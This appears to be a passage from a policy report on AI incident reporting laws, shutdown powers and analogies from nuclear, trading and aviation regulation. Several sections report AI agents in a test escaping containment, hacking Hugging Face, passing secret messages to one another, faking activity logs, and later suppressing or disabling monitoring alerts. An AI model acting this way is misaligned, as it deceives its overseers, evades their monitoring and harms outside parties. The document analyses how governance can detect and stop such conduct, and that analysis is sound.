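That law, also by Wiener, has been in force since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

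- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
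- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.

Only SB 53's deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. If a criminal group stole the weights of a model that could help make biological weapons, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer would have to report the same theft within five days.

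SB 53 gives the developer only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, if a critical safety incident is about to kill or seriously injure someone. This duty applies only if the event already qualifies as a critical safety incident, so a developer that expects its model to hurt people the next day may have no duty under the law to warn anyone beforehand.

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, and it may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law doesn't require officials to do anything more, and it gives no one the power to restrict or stop a model.

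The law also requires little information in an incident report that would help an official decide whether to intervene. Developers must give the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law doesn't require them to report when they discovered the incident, which starts the 15-day reporting period, or whether the model is still running.

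A developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. For a company just over that threshold, the maximum penalty per violation is about 0.2% of revenue. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report but faces no penalty under this provision. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty.

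### When a company's own promise becomes binding

SB 53 can still make a company's own commitment to stop legally binding. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they can be fined for not following it. If a developer promises in its framework to withhold any model above a certain level of risk, releasing such a model would break the law.

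The company decides whether to make such a promise and how strict to make it. It can also remove the promise later if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. A company therefore violates the law mainly by ignoring its commitments without formally changing them.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an accusation of this sort in September 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's complaint that OpenAI had committed to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its new models. The group needed no inside information because it was comparing public promises with public documents. Outsiders would have found it much harder to notice a missing incident report.

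### Why the OpenAI breach fell below California's threshold

At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

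This is clearly right for three of the four categories, since nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception category is harder to rule out. Mission Local describes agents leaving secret messages for one another and faking parts of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring. SB 53 exempts deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The agents were in an evaluation, but it tested their hacking skills, so the exemption may not apply.

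Officials could still have concluded that the deception didn't show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But the law doesn't define "materially", and the developer makes the first judgment, so a company that would rather not report could easily decide that it doesn't have to.

A later case seems closer to the deception category. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). If this happened during ordinary work, the exemption for evaluations would not apply. The state would still have to find that the agents used deception and that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

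Wiener believes that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the July breach. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill's definition of an incident included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The injury requirements in SB 53 would not have applied.

SB 1047 would have been less likely to prevent the breach. The agents escaped during an evaluation, the bill's ban on unreasonable risk exempted evaluations, and OpenAI could already stop its own test. According to Mission Local, the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, well before the attack. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said that OpenAI seemed to have "continued business as usual" despite the warning signs. If so, requiring a shutdown capability would have changed little without a rule about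 when to use it.

Mandatory audits might have helped more. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research investigated the breach, but OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had responded. An auditor with a legal right to information could have asked what OpenAI did about the warning signs in May. However, SB 1047's auditors would have visited once a year, so they might have arrived too late.

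### No public count of incidents

California has not published how many incidents developers have reported. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, where companies and members of the public can file reports, gives no total. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, so journalists can't obtain them that way. The state shares the reports with legislators and the governor, and may redact them first (CalMatters, 2025).

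Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was no secret that no frontier company's models met the law's thresholds when it passed. An absence of reports would therefore be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing serious had happened, that companies had hidden incidents, or that the law defined incidents too narrowly to cover the ones that worry people.

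From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report should show whether the duty to report produces any reports, but probably not how quickly companies corrected the problems, because the law doesn't require them to tell the state. US medical device regulation has many weaknesses, but the FDA's public database let researchers find that companies were reporting late.

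### New York's narrower law

New York followed a path similar to California's, but within a single law. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. "Deploy" included using the model as well as making it available to others, so a company that discovered such a risk after release would arguably have had to withdraw the model.

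Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban and brought the text much closer to SB 53. They also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee it.

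New York kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. A developer that discovers a reportable incident on 4 January 2027 must tell New York by 7 January but can wait until 19 January to tell California. A company that has already prepared one report has little reason to delay the other, so New York's deadline could speed up reporting in California even if California doesn't change its law.

Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the act, criticized Newsom's veto of SB 1047. He told Mission Local that national security depends on planning a response before an attack happens. But his act lost the provision that most resembled a duty to suspend. From January, New York will be able to fine a company that conceals a dangerous incident. If the company reports the incident on time, the state will not be able to fine it for leaving the model running, unless doing so breaks the company's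 own framework or another law.

### Illinois and Colorado

Illinois followed California and New York on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Legislators modeled it on those states' laws (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The act requires large developers to write plans for reducing risk and to undergo independent audits every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). California's failed SB 1047 would also have required annual audits.

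Audits can speed up detection because an auditor can find problems that the company has missed or would prefer not to report. But the company still decides how to respond to the findings, including whether to stop the model, unless another law restricts its choice.

As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI Act targeted discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. It gave a company using a high-risk system up to 90 days to tell the attorney general after discovering that the system had discriminated, but it did not require the company to suspend the system. An employer that found its hiring software rejecting qualified women could have kept using it under the act, although older discrimination laws might have made that risky. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, once it applies, an employer in the same position must suspend the system. Lawmakers later postponed the start of Colorado's act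 to June 2026.

### A lawsuit instead of an order

SB 53 gives officials no power to stop a model, so California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is using the much older law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms the community at large. On 16 November 2026, he sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court over the Hugging Face breach, arguing that the company's practices endanger the public. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change those practices and give up any profits from them.

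A public nuisance claim doesn't depend on SB 53's thresholds, so Bonta can sue over a breach that the Office of Emergency Services considered unreportable. A court could also order changes that no reporting law requires, such as better containment during tests. But the lawsuit came 118 days after OpenAI announced the breach, and no judge has ruled on it yet. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

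The complaint also shows how much an investigation can depend on the company's cooperation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint's claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Bonta accuses the company of withholding "the full universe of incidents" it knew about. These are allegations, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the allegations are accurate, a reporting law with broader definitions would have given the state some of this information months earlier, without a subpoena.

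### California's November 2026 recommendations

Newsom has since revived the idea of a shutdown. In September 2026, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, and agents that defeated their developers' security measures. Kuang (2026) points out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order brought back parts of the bill he had vetoed. It asked a group of experts to consider a shutdown requirement, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), but didn't create one.

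California published its recommendations on 18 November, and *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes them. Developers would have to prepare independently verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input. It would set baseline safety standards, and independent organizations would test models during training, development and deployment.

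These are recommendations to the legislature, not laws. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters article, reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers would have to show that they can shut down their models, and the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would drop from 15 days to 48 hours.

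| Law or proposal | Deadline for incident reports | Provision for stopping a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 72 hours | Developer must be able to shut down, and may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | None, apart from the company's own commitments | In force |
| RAISE Act as passed | 72 hours | Developer may not deploy a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Amended before taking effect |
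| RAISE Act as amended | 72 hours | No ban on deployment | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| California's recommendations | 48 hours | Developer must demonstrate a shutdown, and the state may order one in an emergency | Not law |

The recommendations go further than SB 1047, under which the attorney general would have needed a court order to stop a model. But they don't require a company to suspend a model on its own initiative, at least in the state's summary. The company could keep running the model until officials intervened, unless the new baseline standards required otherwise.

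Officials must also know about the danger before they can use a power that depends on a company's refusal. The current definition would not have required a report of the July breach, so a 48-hour deadline would have made no difference. The recommendation to report more kinds of incident therefore matters more than the shorter deadline. If developers had to report any escape from a test environment, the state could ask what the company was doing about it before deciding whether to order a shutdown.

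California passed two laws this year on the auditors and verification organizations that assess AI systems, but auditors still depend on the companies they assess. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The experts suggest licensing auditors and having state officials consider assigning them to companies, so that an auditor who reports problems doesn't lose the next contract.

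Supporters of a shutdown power say the events of 2026 show that these risks are not hypothetical. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by roughly two years. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its request doesn't mean that it supports a state power to switch off its models.

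Not all opponents of SB 1047 have changed their minds. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who wrote to Newsom in 2024, said after the breach that they didn't regret opposing the bill. Khanna argues that regulation should happen at the federal level. This objection is stronger for a shutdown than for a report, because a shutdown ordered in California could cut off a service nationwide, while a report to the state doesn't affect users elsewhere. But according to the executive order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California, so few other states would be as well placed to enforce a shutdown.

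California's legislators can introduce new bills when they return on 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, would have to sign them. Becerra has promised to work with the legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". An ordinary California statute passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, but a two-thirds vote in each house could make it take effect immediately.

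### Federal proposals and the future of state laws

Congress could override the states before then. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the blueprint's approach as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, then override the states' own rules. The blueprint would also strengthen the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A bipartisan draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, appeared around the same time.

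A single federal law would spare developers from following several sets of reporting rules. But if it only copied the state laws, it would contain no shutdown power, and preemption might prevent California from adding one, depending on the law's wording. Congress could, for example, set a national minimum for incident reports and let states go further.

President Trump has also tried to limit state regulation without waiting for Congress. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A state shutdown power would be an obvious target, especially if California used it against a model that federal agencies relied on.

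Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict, even if it doesn't require them to report to California. State officials might then learn of an incident only if federal officials told them. This would matter little if a federal authority could act on the report, but California would struggle to use an emergency power in time if it learned of the incident late.

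Other federal proposals would go beyond reporting. They include a "kill switch" bill from Lieu and Moran and a Senate draft that would let the government block a model's release. An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy run a testing program for the most advanced AI systems. A developer could not deploy such a system unless it took part in the program and gave the department the information it requested.

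That bill would be triggered by a developer's refusal to cooperate, so officials would not first have to prove that a model was dangerous. But a developer could cooperate fully, do badly in the tests and still release the model, unless Congress later adopted stricter rules. The penalty for deploying without taking part would be at least $1 million a day, or at least $15 million after 15 days. Under SB 53, a developer risks at most $1 million for failing to report a critical safety incident.

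## Can a stop be made automatic, and can an AI system be stopped at all?

Under California's proposed shutdown power, an official would have to decide during an emergency that a model was dangerous enough to switch off. Nuclear and financial regulations avoid some of these decisions by setting limits in advance and requiring the operator to act once a measurement passes one. The same approach could work for AI if people can measure the danger and switch the system off.

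### Reactors outside their limits

The license of a US nuclear power plant includes technical specifications, which set out the conditions under which the plant may run. The company proposes them on the basis of its safety analysis, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can add to them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* requires several kinds of limit:

- Safety limits protect the barriers that hold in radioactivity. If a reactor exceeds one, the company must shut it down and may not restart it without the NRC's permission.
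- Automatic protective devices must act early enough to correct a problem before the reactor reaches a safety limit.
- Limiting conditions for operation set the minimum equipment that must be working. If the plant falls short, the company must shut the reactor down or follow a remedy that the specifications already allow.

One plant's specifications, the NRC's *Limiting Conditions for Operation*, set a shutdown timetable for problems that no more specific rule covers. The reactor must go immediately to hot shutdown, in which the chain reaction has stopped but the plant is still hot. It must then reach cold shutdown within 36 hours, unless the company corrects the problem first.

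The company reports after the stop has begun. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* gives it four hours from the start of a required shutdown to tell the NRC, and requires an immediate report if conditions get worse. A company could still hide a reading, but it has much less room than Philips or Peloton had to argue about whether its evidence amounts to a danger.

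Shutting down can itself be risky. The NRC's *Issue 59* compares shutting down a reactor that has faulty safety equipment with continuing to run it. Shutting down might interrupt the reactor's water supply while part of the emergency cooling system is out of order, and the result depends on how likely that interruption is. For plants that reprocess nuclear fuel, the regulations waive the shutdown if it would further reduce the margin of safety. Reactor operators can depart from their specifications in an emergency to protect the public, but they must tell the NRC within an hour.

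### Trading systems and Knight Capital

Financial regulators deal with much faster failures. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Staff decide when to use it, but a separate rule requires the trading system to disable itself after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. The firm chooses the number, so a careless firm could set it too high.

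Firms must also generate alerts within five seconds of an unusual event and be able to shut a system down without disrupting the market. They must test these arrangements every year. Regulators must be able to reach the monitoring staff whenever the firm is trading, and the firm must test its emergency contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours.

The American equivalent, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires brokers to have controls that reject orders above pre-set credit or capital limits and orders that appear to be mistakes (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

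That rule had applied for about a year when Knight Capital, which handled roughly a tenth of US share trading, had a major software failure. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician updating Knight's order-routing software in late July 2012 missed one of its eight servers. On 1 August, old code on that server did not register that customers' orders had already been filled, so it kept sending more. It turned 212 orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

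No reporting deadline could have helped. Even a one-hour deadline, the shortest that applies to nuclear plants, would have expired after the trading had stopped, and officials would then have needed time to read the report and respond.

Knight's own staff were too slow as well. An internal system sent 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool didn't display the limit, and the software kept trading past it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If these had grown at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million in about one second, so an automatic limit could have prevented nearly all the loss.

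Staff then tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to malfunction too. The SEC found that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. A duty to suspend that relied on staff recognizing the danger, like the one in Article 26 of the EU AI Act, would probably have taken effect too late here.

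Requiring automatic limits doesn't guarantee that companies install them. Rule 15c3-5 already required Knight to have them, and the company did have an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups. Its chief executive had signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, which was much smaller than the trading loss. Knight bore that loss itself, so it had a strong reason to prevent it. An AI developer has less reason to install such limits if the harm falls mainly on other people.

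### Which AI hazards could someone measure?

A reactor limit works because instruments record pressure and temperature continuously, and engineers know roughly what the plant can withstand. Some hazards from AI agents can be limited in a similar way. Software can track the money an agent spends or the number of files it deletes, and cut off its access when the total reaches a fixed limit.

The Hugging Face breach might also have set off a trigger of this kind. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board they had set up, and 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI could have decided in advance to halt the test at the first message between isolated agents. That would have required monitoring the channel they used, and OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion to its own test.

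| Possible trigger | What someone would measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its test environment | Network connections | Monitoring every route out |
| An agent spends or deletes too much | Amounts per minute | Setting a limit that allows normal work |
| Someone copies a model's weights | Access records | Stopping the model doesn't retrieve the copy |
| Triage software misses strokes | Rankings against final diagnoses | Few cases, and diagnoses arrive later |
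| A hiring system rejects qualified women | Selection rates | Deciding who was qualified |
| A model could help make a biological weapon | Test results | Experts must judge what the results mean |

The hospital's triage software falls between the two extremes. Suppose the hospital treats 20 stroke patients a month, and the software normally ranks 5% of them too low. The hospital switches the software off whenever it finds three such errors in a month. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 20%, this rule would catch the fault in the first month about 79% of the time. But it would also trigger a shutdown by chance in about 7.5% of normal months, or roughly once a year. Waiting for a fourth error would reduce the false alarms to about one every five years, but would lower the chance of catching the faulty update in the first month to 59%.

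More data would make the choice easier. Across 50 such hospitals, the provider would expect about 50 errors in a normal month and 200 after the faulty update, and could tell the difference within days of receiving the diagnoses. A numerical trigger for this kind of fault would therefore work better for the provider than for a single hospital, if hospitals share their results.

Even a good numerical trigger covers only the failures that someone thought to measure. A nurse may notice that the software misranks patients who speak little English, although nobody set a limit for that. A law that replaced "reason to consider" with a list of numbers would not cover such problems, so fixed triggers are more useful as an addition to a general duty to suspend.

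### Company thresholds and emergency plans

AI companies' safety frameworks contain thresholds that look a little like a reactor's technical specifications. Amazon, for example, promises not to deploy a model that reaches a "Critical Capability Threshold" until it has put appropriate safeguards in place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the company 25% for its policy on pausing development when it cannot adequately control the risks. The Amazon promises quoted in the paper all concern deployment rather than development. Amazon also judges for itself whether its safeguards are appropriate, whereas a reactor operator needs the regulator's approval for its limits.

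These thresholds mostly govern what a company may release. Perez found that none of the frontier developers' frameworks provided for halting a model that was already running. The promises in the EU's Code of Practice cover running models, but they also depend on the companies' own judgment.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes something closer to the nuclear and trading rules, with different responses depending on how people lose control of an AI system. If the cause is accidental, such as many agents interacting faster than anyone can supervise, the paper recommends automatic "circuit-breakers" to interrupt them, much as exchanges halt trading in a crash. If a system is deliberately working against human control, the paper recommends that officials escalate step by step, from closer monitoring to shutting down data centers and, in the most extreme case,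 power supplies.

Gruetzemacher argues that companies and governments could install circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty. That seems right for a limit on an agent's spending, which affects one company, but it is less clear for a device that could cut off a country's networks, since a false alarm would do enormous damage. The framework also doesn't cover how to detect and verify an incident, so it doesn't settle which measurement should trip the breaker.

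Governments can decide in advance who does what in an emergency, even when no measurement is good enough to trigger a stop automatically. China's Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention, early warning, response and recovery, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has adopted a similar framework for AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites research by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, suggesting that governments are underprepared for a major AI incident in the next one to three years. The paper proposes that companies share their scenarios of how serious losses could occur, so that officials can rehearse their response. A rehearsal could reveal, for example, that officials cannot reach the cloud provider outside working hours.

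### The AI Act's stop button

Suspending an AI system requires a way to stop it. Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can, as appropriate and proportionate, bring them to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. This requirement starts on the same dates as the hospital's duty to suspend. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required a similar capability for the largest models.

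For our hospital, a safe state might mean that the software stops ranking new patients, keeps the existing list visible and alerts the nurses to take over. If the software went blank, the nurses might not know who was waiting. The Act doesn't define a safe state, so the provider has to decide what it is for each product.

Perez objects that such provisions rarely settle who may stop the system, when, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. Article 26 of the AI Act settles part of this by specifying when the hospital must suspend the system. But Article 14 doesn't require the hospital to test the stop button every year, as EU trading rules require of investment firms, or require the system to disable itself at a set limit. It also gives only the people overseeing the system access to the button, so an authority cannot press it.

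Of the 40 instruments that Perez examined, only three contain a binding way to stop an AI system already in operation: the AI Act, Vietnam's AI law and an older South Korean law on "intelligent informatization". The Korean law provides for an emergency shutdown only if a government agency requests it.

### What an order can reach

Most harmful AI systems can be stopped, at least in theory. Perez coded none of the incidents as impossible to stop in principle. Of the 632 cases where the means to stop the system were missing, 506 lacked legal authority and 126 lacked the technology. But among the 35 cases involving systems that act with little supervision, 30 lacked the technology, and 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots.

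The legal figure depends heavily on how Perez classified deepfakes and similar content. The coding rules treated this content as a legal gap, even though no one can reliably screen it in advance. The two language models that coded the incidents gave the same answer on whether a stop was feasible only about 60% of the time. In some of the 506 cases, therefore, a new legal power would probably not have been enough.

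How much an order can achieve depends largely on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | Who can switch it off | What an order to the developer achieves |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | Can end access for every user |
| A cloud partner's service | The cloud company, and the developer if it can revoke access | May require the cloud company's cooperation |
| Only inside the developer's company | The developer | Can end its use, if officials know about it and the law covers it |
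| Computers belonging to people who downloaded it | Each person with a copy | Can end official distribution but not existing use |

A model running on the developer's own service is the easiest to stop. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down systems confined to data centers as relatively straightforward. In June 2026, Anthropic took two models offline worldwide within hours, although the order covered only foreign nationals.

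When a model is offered through a cloud platform, stopping it can involve another company. *Beyond Training* (2026) examines whether providers have documented procedures for slowing access, suspending a customer, retiring a model version and closing a whole platform in a catastrophe. Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI, Anthropic and OpenAI each have these only in part. Retirement procedures typically give customers notice and time to move to another model, so they are of little use in an emergency. Google has a procedure for revoking access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

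An authority that wants a quick stop may therefore need to send an order to the cloud company as well. Platform and cloud companies carried out 34 of the 241 stops in Perez's data. Perez proposes a public emergency power to order these companies to stop a system, which could help when a developer refuses to act or is in another country.

A company can switch off a model it uses only internally as easily as one it offers to the public, but officials are less likely to know about the internal model, and the European Commission's recall power doesn't cover it. Hugging Face's security team stopped an intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing where it came from. The team could protect Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI had to stop the agents.

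An AI system is hardest to stop once its weights have been downloaded. If a released model is small enough to run on computers that nobody monitors, stopping people from using it could become effectively impossible, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). Even if a developer had shared the weights with only a few organizations, verifying that nobody had made further copies would be extremely difficult.

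An order could still limit how widely people use such a model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that running a model at scale takes specialized computing power, usually in large data centers, and costs more than most people can afford. Governments could order those data centers not to run it. That would help against a fraud operation that needs millions of messages a day, but much less if a single answer from the model could help someone make a weapon. Governments could eventually lose this option too, if networks spread the computing across many private machines.

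Duties on deployers matter more for downloaded models. If our hospital ran its triage software on a model downloaded to its own server, an order to the model's developer wouldn't switch it off. The hospital would still have its own duty to suspend, and the authority could order it to stop. This works only if the authority can identify the deployer, so it wouldn't work for an anonymous user at home.

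### Customers who depend on the system

A stop can also fail if customers such as hospitals and power companies can't keep working without the AI system. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, recommends that incident plans support manual fallback, coordination with suppliers and continuity of service. It also recommends preserving evidence. A hurried shutdown could erase the records that explain the fault.

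For our hospital, this means keeping enough nurses trained to rank patients without the software and having them practice regularly. Testing a replacement model may take longer than the original shutdown. A provider could help by keeping the previous version ready, but this only works if the fault began with an update.

This preparation also affects whether anyone orders a stop. Gruetzemacher argues that decision-makers are more likely to authorize an emergency shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable. An official who expects a shutdown to close twenty emergency departments will want much stronger evidence before ordering one than an official who knows that all twenty can switch to manual triage within minutes.

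## Does the threat of suspension discourage reporting?

A company that reports a dangerous fault gives the authority evidence for ordering a shutdown, so it has a reason to find and report fewer faults. It can monitor its system less closely, or classify the faults it finds as too minor to report. It can also delay a report until it has repaired the fault and a shutdown would look pointless. If enough companies do this, an authority that gains the power to suspend systems could know less than it did when companies only had a duty to report.

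Supporters of suspension powers reply that a report protects nobody if the authority can't act on it, which is roughly the situation in California under SB 53. They also argue that the law can punish concealment so that a company is worse off hiding an incident than reporting it. Whether it does depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of discovery.

### When reporting pays

A company that cares only about money will report a fault if the chance of being found out, multiplied by the penalty for hiding it, exceeds the expected cost of any action that results from the report.

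Suppose a suspension would cost an AI developer $40 million, and one report in four leads to a suspension. Reporting then has an expected cost of $10 million. If a hidden fault has a 20% chance of being discovered, the penalty for hiding it must exceed $50 million to make reporting cheaper than hiding (0.2 × $50 million = $10 million). These numbers and those in the table are invented.

| Situation | Expected cost of reporting | Penalty needed to make reporting pay |
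|---|---|---|
| One report in four leads to suspension; 20% chance of discovery | $10 million | Over $50 million |
| The same, but every report leads to suspension | $40 million | Over $200 million |
| The same as the first case, but with a 50% chance of discovery | $10 million | Over $20 million |
| The same as the first case, but discovery also leads to suspension | $10 million | Over $10 million |

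A law that suspended every reported system would therefore need very high penalties for concealment. Companies have less reason to hide incidents if the authority assesses each report and suspends only the systems that need it. The threat of suspension can even encourage reporting if hiding a fault makes suspension more likely. California's regulator, for example, treated Cruise's incomplete account of its crash as a reason to suspend the company's permits.

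SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is far below any of these figures. The European Commission can fine a general-purpose model provider up to 3% of turnover, which would be $60 million for a company with a turnover of $2 billion. That would be enough in the first case only if the company expected a fine close to the maximum.

The calculation also holds only if the company knows about the fault. A penalty for concealment doesn't apply to a company that never looked for faults, and neither do most reporting deadlines in AI law. Under American aviation guidance, by contrast, the reporting deadline for pilots who want protection from punishment can run from the date when they "should have been aware" of a violation.

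Removing the threat of suspension wouldn't guarantee prompt reports. Medical device manufacturers sent the FDA hundreds of thousands of reports more than six months late, although the agency had not ordered a recall since 1992.

### Limited immunity for American pilots

Aviation regulators have tried both punishing and protecting people who report their own mistakes. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountaintop in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, killing 92 people. *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

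The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975. Most aviation organizations opposed it because they distrusted the agency, which could punish their members. In April 1976, NASA, which has no such power, took over receiving the reports and removing names from them. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a law journal comment, says the number of reports rose about tenfold. The FAA seems to have offered to waive punishment before NASA became involved, so NASA's independence probably mattered as well as the waiver.

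In an earlier program, the FAA offered immunity for reports of near misses between aircraft, then withdrew it. Reports fell so sharply that the agency abandoned the program. This account comes from aviation organizations that were defending immunity before Congress, so they had an interest in attributing the drop to its withdrawal.

Immunity also hindered enforcement. At first, one timely report protected everyone involved in an incident. In 1976 and 1977, the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots but said immunity had blocked another 116. At least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation. The head of the FAA tried to abolish immunity in 1979 but settled for narrowing it to the person who files the report.

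The current terms are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The agency may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the pilot had no other violation on record in the previous five years. The protection excludes crimes, accidents and conduct that reveals a lack of competence, so the FAA can still suspend a pilot in those cases.

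The system continued to receive reports after the immunity was narrowed. It received more than 5,000 a year in the late 1970s and now generally receives over 10,000 a month, though online forms and growth in air traffic must explain part of the increase.

The reports have also led to corrections. One pilot flying to Las Vegas at night was cleared to descend to 3,500 feet, then learned that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. The pilot's report was the second of its kind. After NASA passed on the warning, the FAA changed its procedures to remove the hazard, without needing to know either pilot's name.

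### Danish air traffic controllers

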